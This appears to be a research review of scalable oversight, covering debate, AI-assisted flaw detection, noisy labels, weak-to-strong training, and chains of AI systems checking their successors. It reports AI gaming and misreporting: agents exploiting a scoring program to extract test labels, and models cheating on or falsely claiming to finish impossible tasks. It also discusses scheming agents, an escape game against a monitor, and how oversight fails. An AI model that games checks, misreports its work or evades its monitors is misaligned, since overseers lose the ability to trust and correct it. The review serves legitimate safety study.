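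Disagreement resolution did better overall, at 62%, but hardly involved the judge. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the advisers' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. Most errors therefore came from advisers agreeing on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement resolution's advantage over debate was largest for the weakest judges and disappeared for stronger ones.

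This is the closest any of these studies comes to a breakdown by difficulty, since HLE is the hardest of the three collections for leading models. Debate helped least on HLE, as one would expect if judges can't follow either side once questions become hard enough. But the collections also differ in subject and in the mix of questions on which the advisers disagreed, so the decline is only suggestive.

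### Working with AI across many tasks

Help might work in some domains and fail in others. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 items from nine sources. The tasks included reading comprehension, graduate-level science, factual questions, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. Over 420 people without special expertise answered the questions, as did OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

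With one source on which the AI was almost perfect left out, the AI got 68.9% of items right, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of about three people. Using people's answers where the AI was unsure raised accuracy to 69.3% at best. The researchers estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the true gain may well be zero. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect selection between the two would raise accuracy only to about 78%.

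Xu and colleagues next tried two kinds of help on 122 of the items where the AI was least confident. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Others saw the question split into smaller parts, most of them already answered by the AI, and answered the parts it was unsure about. The AI then combined the answers to all the parts into a final answer.

| Accuracy of individual answers | No help | Two suggested answers | Smaller parts |
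|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI's own answer wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

The suggestions helped people mostly when the AI was right. The gain when the AI was wrong could be due to chance, and those are the cases where an overseer has to be useful. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Comparing participants with and without suggestions probably understates the effect of AI help, since those without them could also search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively.

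Splitting up the questions helped on some tasks with separate steps, such as finding a politician who took office in the same year as two other events. It failed completely on the 17 items about deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person could answer them all correctly without ever checking for deception.

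People did slightly better than the AI on the transcripts that example comes from (83% against 82%). They noticed attempts at social manipulation, such as coaxing out an email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. A tool that showed each what the other tends to miss might extend the range of threats both can detect, but the study did not test one.

Xu and colleagues report results by task, by the AI's confidence, and by whether the AI was right. Its confidence is a rough stand-in for difficulty, since people were also less accurate on the items where the AI was unsure. Confidence doesn't work as a stand-in on the transcripts about deception, where the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

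### Did the rater find the actual error?

Most of these studies count right answers, so they can't distinguish a rater who found an error from one who guessed or followed the tool. FindTheFlaws provides the information needed to tell them apart, because expert notes explain or locate the error in most of its flawed answers. Its five collections contain questions with long answers, both correct and flawed, in medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and Lojban.

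Recchia and colleagues asked raters to do two tasks, deciding whether an answer or a sentence within it is flawed and identifying the actual error. A language model graded the second task by comparing the rater's explanation with the expert's. The researchers also measured how well other experts did, in most cases working alone.

| Material | Flawed items rejected (hit rate) | Correct items rejected (false alarm rate) | Error identified |
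|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 98% | 1% | not measured |
| Surgery, single sentences | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Lojban, single sentences | 87% | 1% | 87% |
| Law, single sentences | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Medical exam questions, whole answers | 44% | 8% | 34% |

The clinicians who judged the medical exam answers missed more than half of the wrong ones, although they typically spent about half an hour on a question and could search the internet. The researchers had chosen mostly questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so these answers may be unusually persuasive. The surgery baseline is a majority vote of three clinicians, so it probably looks better than a single expert would.

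In law, the experts rejected 82% of the flawed sentences but identified the recorded error in only 59% of them. Some of the gap may come from the grading, since two lawyers can describe the same mistake differently or object to different faults in the same sentence. When explanations gave the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, experts identified the recorded fault in only 26% of cases. A rater who checks only the verdict will approve such explanations.

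These baselines can show what kind of help a tool provides. If raters with the tool reject more flawed answers and identify more of the errors, they are detecting more. If they reject more without identifying more, they may be following the tool's suspicions or becoming readier to object, which the false alarm rate would help to show. The experts' scores also indicate how much room there is for improvement. On most of the collections, however, the best models that Recchia and colleagues tested in 2025 matched or beat the experts. Lojban was the clear exception, so in the other subjects experts may no longer reliably serve as the more capable group that a sandwiching experiment needs.

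For mathematics and graduate-level science, the comparison figures for identifying errors come from a language model that saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side. They measure how consistently a reader can locate a known error, not how often an unaided expert would notice it.

The collections also lack a common scale of difficulty, so the drop from programs to medical exam questions could reflect the subject, the length of the answers or the people who judged them. Researchers could build a scale from one group's attempts to solve the problems, then have a second group judge the annotated answers, half with the tool and half without. If the tool lets raters keep detecting errors on harder problems, the second group's hit rate should start to fall at a higher difficulty with the tool than without it, at a similar false alarm rate.

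## How far can a model improve on human labels that get worse with difficulty?

Even with good tools, raters will face some tasks on which their labels are only slightly better than guesses. A developer can collect more labels so that the errors cancel out, or train a model that is more accurate than the labels it learned from. Both approaches can work when raters' errors are random but tend to fail when raters make the same mistakes for the same reasons.

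### The price of a reliable label

Suppose n raters each choose between two answers, each rater is right with probability p, and they err independently. The developer adopts the majority's choice. If a right vote counts as +1 and a wrong vote as −1, a single vote averages 2p − 1 and has a variance of 4p(1 − p). The total of n votes averages n(2p − 1), but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of n, so with enough votes the average outweighs the noise. The majority is right when the total is positive, which happens with a probability of roughly

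Φ( √n × (2p − 1) / √(4p(1 − p)) )

To make the majority right 95% of the time, the expression in brackets has to reach 1.645, which gives

n ≈ 2.706 × 4p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)²

When p is close to one half, 4p(1 − p) is close to 1, so the number of raters needed grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)². Halving the raters' edge over chance therefore roughly quadruples the number needed. It takes about 65 raters at p = 0.60, about 1,690 at p = 0.52 and about 6,760 at p = 0.51. At p = 0.50 no number is enough, and below that, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate. At p = 0.48, a single rater is right 48% of the time, a majority vote of 65 raters 37% of the time, and a majority vote of 1,690 raters only 5% of the time.

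Developers rarely hire dozens of raters for one question. But a reward model pools labels from many similar questions, so roughly the same arithmetic gives the number of labels it needs for each kind of question.

### When raters make the same mistake

The formula assumes that raters err independently. Suppose they are right 60% of the time on average, but questions come in two kinds. On 70% of questions, each rater is right 75% of the time. On the other 30%, something misleading, such as a convincing false citation, lowers this to 25%. A majority of 65 raters is almost always right on the first kind and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right on 70% of all questions, whereas a majority of 65 independent raters with the same average would be right on 95%. Hiring more raters doesn't help, and training a model for their approval may increase the share of misleading questions, because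 it favours the errors that most raters miss.

The developer can't detect the problem from the votes, because about three quarters of the raters agree on every question, whether the majority is right or wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a similar result for supervisors who give numerical scores. If every supervisor's score is too high by the same amount, the scores match those accurate supervisors would give if the true values were that much higher. Disagreement between supervisors therefore reveals how their errors differ, but not the error they share.

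### What each shape does to the training signal

The table shows how accurately raters would choose between a flawed and a correct answer, given the invented hit rates used earlier to illustrate gradual decline (90, 75, 60, 45 and 30%) and collapse (90, 88, 86, 22 and 14%). These figures assume a false alarm rate of 10% and independent errors.

| Difficulty band | Gradual: accuracy | Gradual: raters for a 95% majority | Collapse: accuracy | Collapse: raters for a 95% majority |
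|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1 | 97% | 1 |
| 2 | 92% | 3 | 96% | 1 |
| 3 | 86% | 5 | 95% | 1 |
| 4 | 79% | 7 | 64% | about 30 |
| 5 | 70% | 15 | 56% | about 210 |

Under gradual decline, settling a comparison takes more labels as difficulty rises, but the number stays manageable. With 2,100 labels, a developer could settle 140 comparisons in band 5 under gradual decline, 10 after the collapse, and none if the hit rate fell to the false alarm rate. After the collapse, the gap between those two rates in band 5 is also so small that a few mistakes shared by raters could erase it, so in practice the signal probably ends at the boundary between bands 3 and 4.

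If the shape of the decline depends on the domain, a developer can buy useful labels in some fields but not in others. Zhou and colleagues' non-expert raters could probably have supplied good labels for short sums, but not for questions about the largest city near Akil. A model trained on both sets of labels might get better at arithmetic while its wrong answers about geography became more convincing.

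### Training directly on noisy verdicts

Developers can also skip the voting and reward a model with individual verdicts, errors included. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They summarise the checker's quality as

J = share of correct answers approved − share of wrong answers approved

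which is the same as the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. If w is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, their simplest model gives

dw/dt = −η × (J / s) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other quantities are all positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training has no systematic effect. If it is negative, which corresponds to inverted judgement, wrong answers take over.

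When J is above zero, noise only slows learning. Late in training, the time needed to reach a given error rate is proportional to 1/J. J is 0.80 in band 1. In band 5 it is 0.20 under gradual decline, so training would take 4 times as long as in band 1, and 0.04 after the collapse, so training would take 20 times as long. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python programs. As predicted, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

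The result is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on J being the same for all wrong answers to a question, and real checkers miss some kinds of error far more than others. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with real test suites that let some wrong programs through. As the theory predicts when J is positive, wrong programs did not become more common in any of the three model families, but their share trended downward in only one. In one run, close to half of the mistaken reward went to real bugs, mostly in a predictable group of tasks. J also changes as the model changes. In the reading experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, the estimates given earlier imply that J fell from about 0.14 before the model was trained for approval to about −0.17 afterwards.

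A developer who knows the checker's error rates can correct for them. If a is the false acceptance rate and b the false alarm rate, the corrected reward is

(R − a) / (1 − a − b)

where R is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. The denominator is J. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), researchers set a to 10% and b to 20%, so an approval counted as 1.29 and a rejection as −0.14. On average across six mathematics benchmarks, the corrected rewards brought models close to the results of training with perfect ones. In band 5 after the collapse, an approval would count as 3.5 and a rejection as −21.5. The correction would then magnify chance variation in the verdicts enormously, and small mistakes in the estimates of a and b could reverse its effect.

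Even with perfect verdicts, rewards can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Rad and colleagues point out that if all of a model's attempts at a question are wrong, there is no correct answer to reinforce.

### Students that outperform their teachers

A model can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that learns the general pattern will still give the right answer in most of those cases, because the errors have no pattern to learn. If the wrong labels are instead on all the answers with impressive but irrelevant references, the model can learn to approve answers for their impressive references.

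The best-known test is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023), which used a small language model in place of the human rater.

1. They trained the small model (the teacher) on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a much larger model (the student) on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

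The share of the performance gap recovered is the student's gain over the teacher, divided by the gain it would have made if trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
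| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the gap was small |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The third task is what a reward model does, so it is the most relevant to human feedback. It also had the worst results. On the language tasks, the researchers also tried rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

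The students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate the teacher perfectly and so do no better. More labels can therefore make the student worse. But larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones.

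People may be easier to imitate than small language models. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have a clear internal representation of human behavior, which could make human mistakes easier for them to copy. They also note that their student models were trained on a great deal of text by capable people, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit.

In Li and Cai's theory, a student filters out the teachers' errors that it can't represent and inherits those that it can. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 when it can't represent the teachers' largest errors and 6 when it can. The theory covers simple linear learners. If it carries over to large language models, they would tend to inherit errors in human labels, because they can represent almost any human habit, including a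 preference for long answers.

### Later weak-to-strong results

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its teachers when the kind of data changed. Their method, which learns how much weight to give each of several teachers, beat the alternatives by over 30% on the changed data.

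*Trust Functions* (2026) trained a predictor of which teacher labels were correct, then trained students only on the labels it rated most trustworthy. On factual questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, these students did about as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. The predictor used the teacher's internal activations, which developers can't get from human raters. The signals they can get, such as a rater's confidence or response time, may be much less informative.

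In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used a chat preference task, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had done worst. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost that Anthropic puts at about $18,000.

The 97% probably overstates what such methods would achieve with human labels. The agents could submit unlimited predictions to a scoring program that knew the right answers, and they used it to select lucky runs and even to extract the labels of individual test items. The best method carried over to mathematics and coding data, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a percentage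 point, which could be noise.

### Training on easy questions only

A developer could also avoid bad labels by training only on questions that raters can judge, and hope that the model applies what it learns to harder ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing a model's scores on hard questions after no training, training on easy questions and training on hard questions. Across four sets of questions in science, general knowledge and school mathematics, training on easy questions usually achieved between 70% and 100% of the gain from training on hard ones. For example, if the three scores were 50%, 58% and 60%, easy training would have achieved 80% of the gain.

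Training on easy questions sometimes gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones did, as when the researchers mislabelled 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. On college science questions, training on 8th-grade questions achieved 74% of the possible gain and training on 3rd-grade questions achieved 57%.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) extended the idea to reward models, training one on human supervision of easier competition problems and using it to score solutions to harder ones. A model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% of a standard set of problems, using the reward model to choose from 1,024 attempts at each. The score is modest by current standards, but neither model had any human supervision on the two hardest levels.

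Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) challenged these results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used thousands of language models' answers to six benchmarks to estimate each question's difficulty with the Rasch model, sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty, and trained models on one group at a time. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. It helped less as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes left the model worse than it was before training. On one broad knowledge test, models trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but their performance fell quickly on the harder half.

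The two studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used measures of difficulty for people, such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that such measures barely match what is hard for language models. Difficulty for people determines how good the labels are, while difficulty for the model seems to determine how far training generalizes. A question that raters often get wrong may be close in difficulty, for the model, to questions they can label reliably.

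The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that this was the only method tested that did not improve performance on hard problems after training on easy ones. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did best. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on easier problems also failed to improve performance on harder ones, while training on hard problems helped with easy ones. Training on easy problems evidently can improve performance on hard ones, but developers can't yet predict when it will.

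### Wrong answers and wrong steps

He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, trained a model on worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and varied the share with a wrong final answer from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, varied by only 4.6 percentage points across that range. Training on solutions to the hard problems with 90% wrong answers gave accuracy about 11 points higher than training on solutions to easier parts of the same problems with 10% wrong answers.

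The wrong solutions in that experiment came from capable OpenAI models. When the researchers used other AI models as teachers, results got much worse, although the share of wrong final answers was similar. They read 60 wrong solutions per teacher and counted the steps that were illogical or irrelevant. A sound step that used a wrong number from earlier did not count as an error. The following results come from students that also learned from the same easier subproblems.

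| Teacher | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps | Student's accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 11.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 82% | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| Command-R (March 2024) | about 90% | 62.6% | 24.6% |

In a 13-step solution, an error rate of 11.7% means one or two wrong steps, and 62.6% means about eight. A student can learn a lot from a solution with one mistake near the end, but very little from one that makes no sense.

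This supports the claim that wrong steps predict the value of supervision better than wrong answers do, but the evidence is limited. It covers five teachers, all AI models, which also differ in style and clarity. On one of the five tests, the first two teachers in the table swapped places. The researchers did not insert extra wrong steps into one teacher's solutions, which would have isolated the cause.

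The result also helps to explain why this study favoured noisy hard material while Hase and colleagues favoured clean easy material. In Hase and colleagues' test of noisy labels, each label was a single choice from a list, so a wrong label contained nothing useful. A flawed worked solution may still have mostly correct steps. Human approval is more like a single choice, because a rater who approves a flawed proof gives the same signal whether the flaw is a slip or a fallacy. Asking raters to mark individual steps might therefore preserve more information as problems get harder.

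### Is there a fixed ceiling?

In most of these experiments, the student models were more accurate than their supervisors, so the supervisors' accuracy is not an upper limit. Researchers still disagree about whether some other limit applies on tasks that people judge badly.

One argument for a limit is that raters who can no longer check an answer fall back on similar cues, such as fluency and references, so they make the same mistakes, and a strong model can easily learn these cues. Theoretical work in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends the concern to hard-to-judge research tasks with no clear criterion of success. It argues that human feedback is unreliable there and that skills learned on checkable tasks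 may not carry over. It attributes models' good writing to training on similar tasks with human or AI feedback, rather than to such transfer.

The best counterargument is that a capable model may already represent the right answer, so the labels only have to indicate which of its judgements to report. One method from Anthropic's experiment, which recovered 93% of the gap, looks for a direction in the student's internal activations along which its judgements are consistent. The search doesn't show which end of that direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. That step only requires the labels to be right more often than wrong, and with enough of them, 60% accuracy would work nearly as well as 90%. If raters were wrong more often than right, the method would pick the wrong end.

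Each side may be right about different tasks. Where detection declines gradually, the labels are still better than chance on average, and a strong student can probably do much better than its raters. Beyond a collapse, the labels may be no better than chance, and where raters share a bias they may be worse than chance. The developer can't tell which case applies from the labels alone. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without verified labels, but the student should weight two supervisors 5/8 and 3/8 in one, and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

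In their model, a few verified labels are enough to choose between supervisors, and the number needed depends on the number of supervisors, not the complexity of the student. The experiments so far had access to far more. Burns and colleagues checked their students against correct answers many times while developing their methods, and Anthropic's agents had unlimited access to a scoring program. Hase and colleagues concede that their findings may not hold for unsolved scientific questions, where almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels. For such questions, a developer may have to wait for an experiment or a formal proof to get even one verified label.

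## Can each generation of AI check the next if detection falls with the capability gap?

When people can no longer judge an AI system's work, a slightly weaker system might be able to. Several plans for overseeing very capable systems repeat this step, so that each generation of AI checks the next. Every check has to succeed, because one missed fault can put an untrustworthy system in charge of the later checks. Estimates from games between AI systems suggest that, across a large gap in ability, even the best sequence of checks would fail between 48% and 91% of the time.

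### The plan of small steps

Suppose people can check system A but not system D, which is far more capable. They check A, then use it to help check B, which is only slightly stronger. If B passes, it helps them check C, and C helps them check D, so no checker has to judge a system far above its own level.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight. They trace a similar idea to a plan OpenAI published in 2023 to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it help oversee more capable systems. Iterated distillation and amplification is a related method that keeps a person in every round. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it, a person splits a complex task into easier ones for weaker AI systems to solve. Developers then train those systems to reproduce what the person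 achieved with their help, and the improved systems help the person in the next round.

All these plans assume that detection declines gradually enough for a checker to catch nearly all the faults in a slightly stronger system. Engels and colleagues tried to measure whether it does.

### Skill at oversight and general ability

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. Each AI model receives two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

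p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of games against an equally rated opponent, 24% against one rated 200 points higher and 9% against one rated 400 points higher.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, expecting a curve with three parts. Below some threshold, extra ability makes no difference because the model still loses. Above it, skill at the game rises linearly with general ability, then levels off because nobody can improve on perfect play. The slope of the rising part is the number of rating points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability.

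They first tested this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who says "16" can always win, because the opponent can only reach 17 to 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are winning numbers, so the first player can always win. Models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings followed the expected curve, flattening once they had found the perfect strategy. The weaker models fit the curve less well.

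Engels and colleagues suspect that their measure of general ability is partly responsible. They used Chatbot Arena ratings, which are independent of the games but may partly reflect how well a model pleases users.

### Four oversight games

The researchers used 14 models in four games between February and April 2025. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o, so the results don't cover the stronger models released since.

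- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among the players through discussion and voting.
- In the debate game, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two models and picks a side.
- In the code game, one model hides a fault in a working program and another judges whether the program contains one.
- In the escape game, one model plays an AI system trying to break out of a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates what happens.

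Overseers improved with general ability in all four games, but their opponents did not always improve. On three of the four sets of debate questions, more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth set, neither side improved much. The opponents' skill also stayed about the same in the escape game. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the villagers improved faster.

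The code game showed the most worrying pattern, since opponents gained much more from extra ability than overseers did. But more capable opponents won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, and the working faults were no harder to spot. Their larger gains are therefore weak evidence that more capable models make subtler errors.

### One large step or several small ones

To calculate the chance that a whole sequence succeeds, Engels and colleagues use two gaps between the first overseer and the final system. The general gap is the difference in general ability. The domain gap is the final system's lead over the first overseer in the game itself. If the sequence has n equal steps and both slopes are 1, the opponent's lead in every game is

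lead = domain gap − general gap + (general gap / n)

Suppose the general gap is 500 points and the domain gap is 300. An opponent with the same general ability as its overseer would then be 200 points behind in the game. In each of n steps, the opponent's general ability is 500/n points above its overseer's, which raises its game rating by the same amount. Every check has to succeed, so if each succeeds with probability p, the whole sequence succeeds with probability pⁿ.

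| Steps | Opponent's lead in each game | Chance that one check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |
| 10 | −150 | 70% | 3% |

Two steps beat one because halving the step nearly triples the chance of passing each check, to 43%. A second check is worth adding if that chance is at least 39%. A third check would need to raise it to 57% but raises it only to 55%. Smaller steps bring less and less benefit because even an overseer facing an opponent of equal ability wins only 76% of the time here, while each extra check adds another chance to fail.

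The overseer's advantage at equal ability therefore matters more than the number of steps. If the domain gap were also 500, the overseer would have no such advantage, and a single step would be best and would succeed 5% of the time. If the final system were instead 300 points behind the first overseer in the game, one step would succeed 85% of the time and three steps 93%. Engels and colleagues prove that, in games that strongly favour the overseer, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of general ability.

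The researchers found that for some combinations of gaps in such games, the best sequence of small steps raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

### Success across a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues then applied the calculation to their four games, using the slopes and starting levels they had measured.

| Game | Overseer's skill as ability rises | Opponent's skill as ability rises | Best sequence succeeds at a general gap of 400 |
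|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Escape | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

The escape game had the lowest success rate, although its slopes favour the overseer. The best sequence of steps can't do worse than a single step, so a 9.4% success rate means the first overseer was at least 390 points behind the final system. Small steps help only when weaker opponents are easier to catch. They do little to close the gap in this game because weaker opponents played almost as well as stronger ones.

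These percentages are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no pair in the experiments had a gap of 400. The researchers also tested only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes the steps are independent. They acknowledge that errors in one step could make errors in the next more or less likely.

The percentages also assume that every system tries to defeat its overseer. The researchers instructed their models to do so, but real systems may not. In the two-step example above, suppose each new system has a 10% chance of working against its overseer. The chance that no such system gets past its overseer is then about 89% instead of 18%. But a developer relying on that figure would need separate evidence for the 10%.

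Even a fairly reliable sequence becomes risky when repeated. If a developer oversees a new system this way every six months, and the oversight fails 10% of the time, the chance of no failures drops below half after seven rounds, or three and a half years.

Developers could add other safeguards, such as control protocols, which are meant to work even if an AI system deliberately tries to subvert them. Bodkin and colleagues report that researchers already apply these protocols to AI agents as they run, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a full argument that the protocols make a potentially hostile, powerful system safe to deploy.

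### Overseers whose skill has stopped rising

Engels and colleagues' calculation covers only the rising part of each curve, because the flat parts have a simple effect on the best choice of steps. If an overseer is on the upper flat part, a more capable overseer would do no better, so a single step is best. If it is on the lower flat part, the best sequence is the same as for an overseer at the threshold where skill starts to rise.

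This reasoning is sound for choosing the steps, but the flat parts can greatly change the chance of success. In the example with gaps of 500 and 300, two steps succeed 18% of the time because the middle system is a better overseer than the first. If it were no better, the second check would succeed 15% of the time instead of 43%, and the whole sequence 6% of the time, so the developer would do better to check the final system directly.

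Having each generation of AI check the next can lose its main advantage on the lower flat part of the curve. A system still below the threshold adds another check, but it is no better at oversight than its predecessor. The first useful step has to reach a system above the threshold, even if that is a large jump.

On the upper flat part, the overseer's skill stays fixed while opponents may keep improving. An overseer that trails by 300 points wins 15% of the time, but only 1% if its opponent gains another 500 points. Overseers in the code game may already be close to this situation, since their skill hardly rose with ability.

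The estimates for a gap of 400 assume that neither side's skill levels off. They are too high if overseers stop improving first and too low if opponents do.

### When the decline is steep

In this framework, the opponent's slope determines how quickly detection falls as the gap widens. An overseer's success rate drops from 90% to 10% as its opponent gains 763 rating points in the game. If the opponent's slope is 1, this drop takes 763 points of general ability, which looks like a gradual decline. If the slope is 4, it takes 191 points, and a single new release could cross that range.

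The games can't show a sharper drop than that. The Elo formula is a smooth curve, like a psychometric function, and the researchers joined the ratings with straight lines, so a sudden failure would probably appear as a steep slope or a poor fit.

The plan may still work if detection collapses. The table applies the invented hit rates used earlier to illustrate gradual decline (90, 75, 60, 45 and 30%) and collapse (90, 88, 86, 22 and 14%) to capability gaps of one to five units. It shows the chance of crossing a total gap of six units without missing a flaw.

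| Sequence | Gradual decline | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps of one unit | 53% | 53% |
| Three steps of two units | 42% | 68% |
| Two steps of three units | 36% | 74% |
| Two steps planned at three units that turn out to be four | 20% | 5% |

If the developer knows where the collapse starts and stays just short of it, the plan works better than under gradual decline. But a misjudged step does much more harm. Developers learn how capable a model is only after training it, so they can't always choose the size of the gap.

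### Errors without sabotage

The opponents in Engels and colleagues' work try to win. Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan of small steps could fail even if no AI system is working against its overseers. They apply this argument to alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems act as their developers intend.

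In their version, human researchers and many copies of Agent N study how to make Agent N+1 safe. They then write a safety assessment that estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the team that assesses Agent N+2. The agents take over more of the research as they improve. A small capability gap at each stage is meant to keep the work of making Agent N+1 safe within Agent N's abilities.

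Bowkis and colleagues worry about a safety assessment that convinces everyone but is wrong. They set aside deliberate sabotage. They also exclude the case where the team finds no way to make Agent N+1 safe, because the developer would then know it had failed.

This could happen because much of the work has no clear standard of success and people tend to misjudge it in similar ways. Nobody can safely test whether a very capable system would cause a disaster, so researchers run indirect tests, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply. Human researchers make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in automated research to be harder to find.

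- Developers train agents to produce research that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not make and may not look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
- Copies of an agent share their internal parameters, training data and training methods, so their studies are more likely to be wrong in the same way.
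- Agents can produce far more research than people, and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections between studies.
- Arguments that a system far beyond human ability is safe may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Experiments support the claims about training for approval and about shared mistakes, and growing volume has reduced code review in at least one company. The claim about arguments that people can't follow is a prediction, although some mathematicians already struggle to understand AI-written proofs in their own field.

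Current models also misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors today, but the worry is about tasks where they can't.

### How sound studies can add up to a wrong conclusion

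An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is competent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest Agent N+1 is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

For example, suppose a developer thinks before reading the papers that there is a 50% chance the agent is scheming. Each paper would reach a reassuring result for any safe agent and for half of all scheming ones. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to 0.1%.

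Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming. The probability of scheming is then 9%, about 90 times as high. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave it at 9%.

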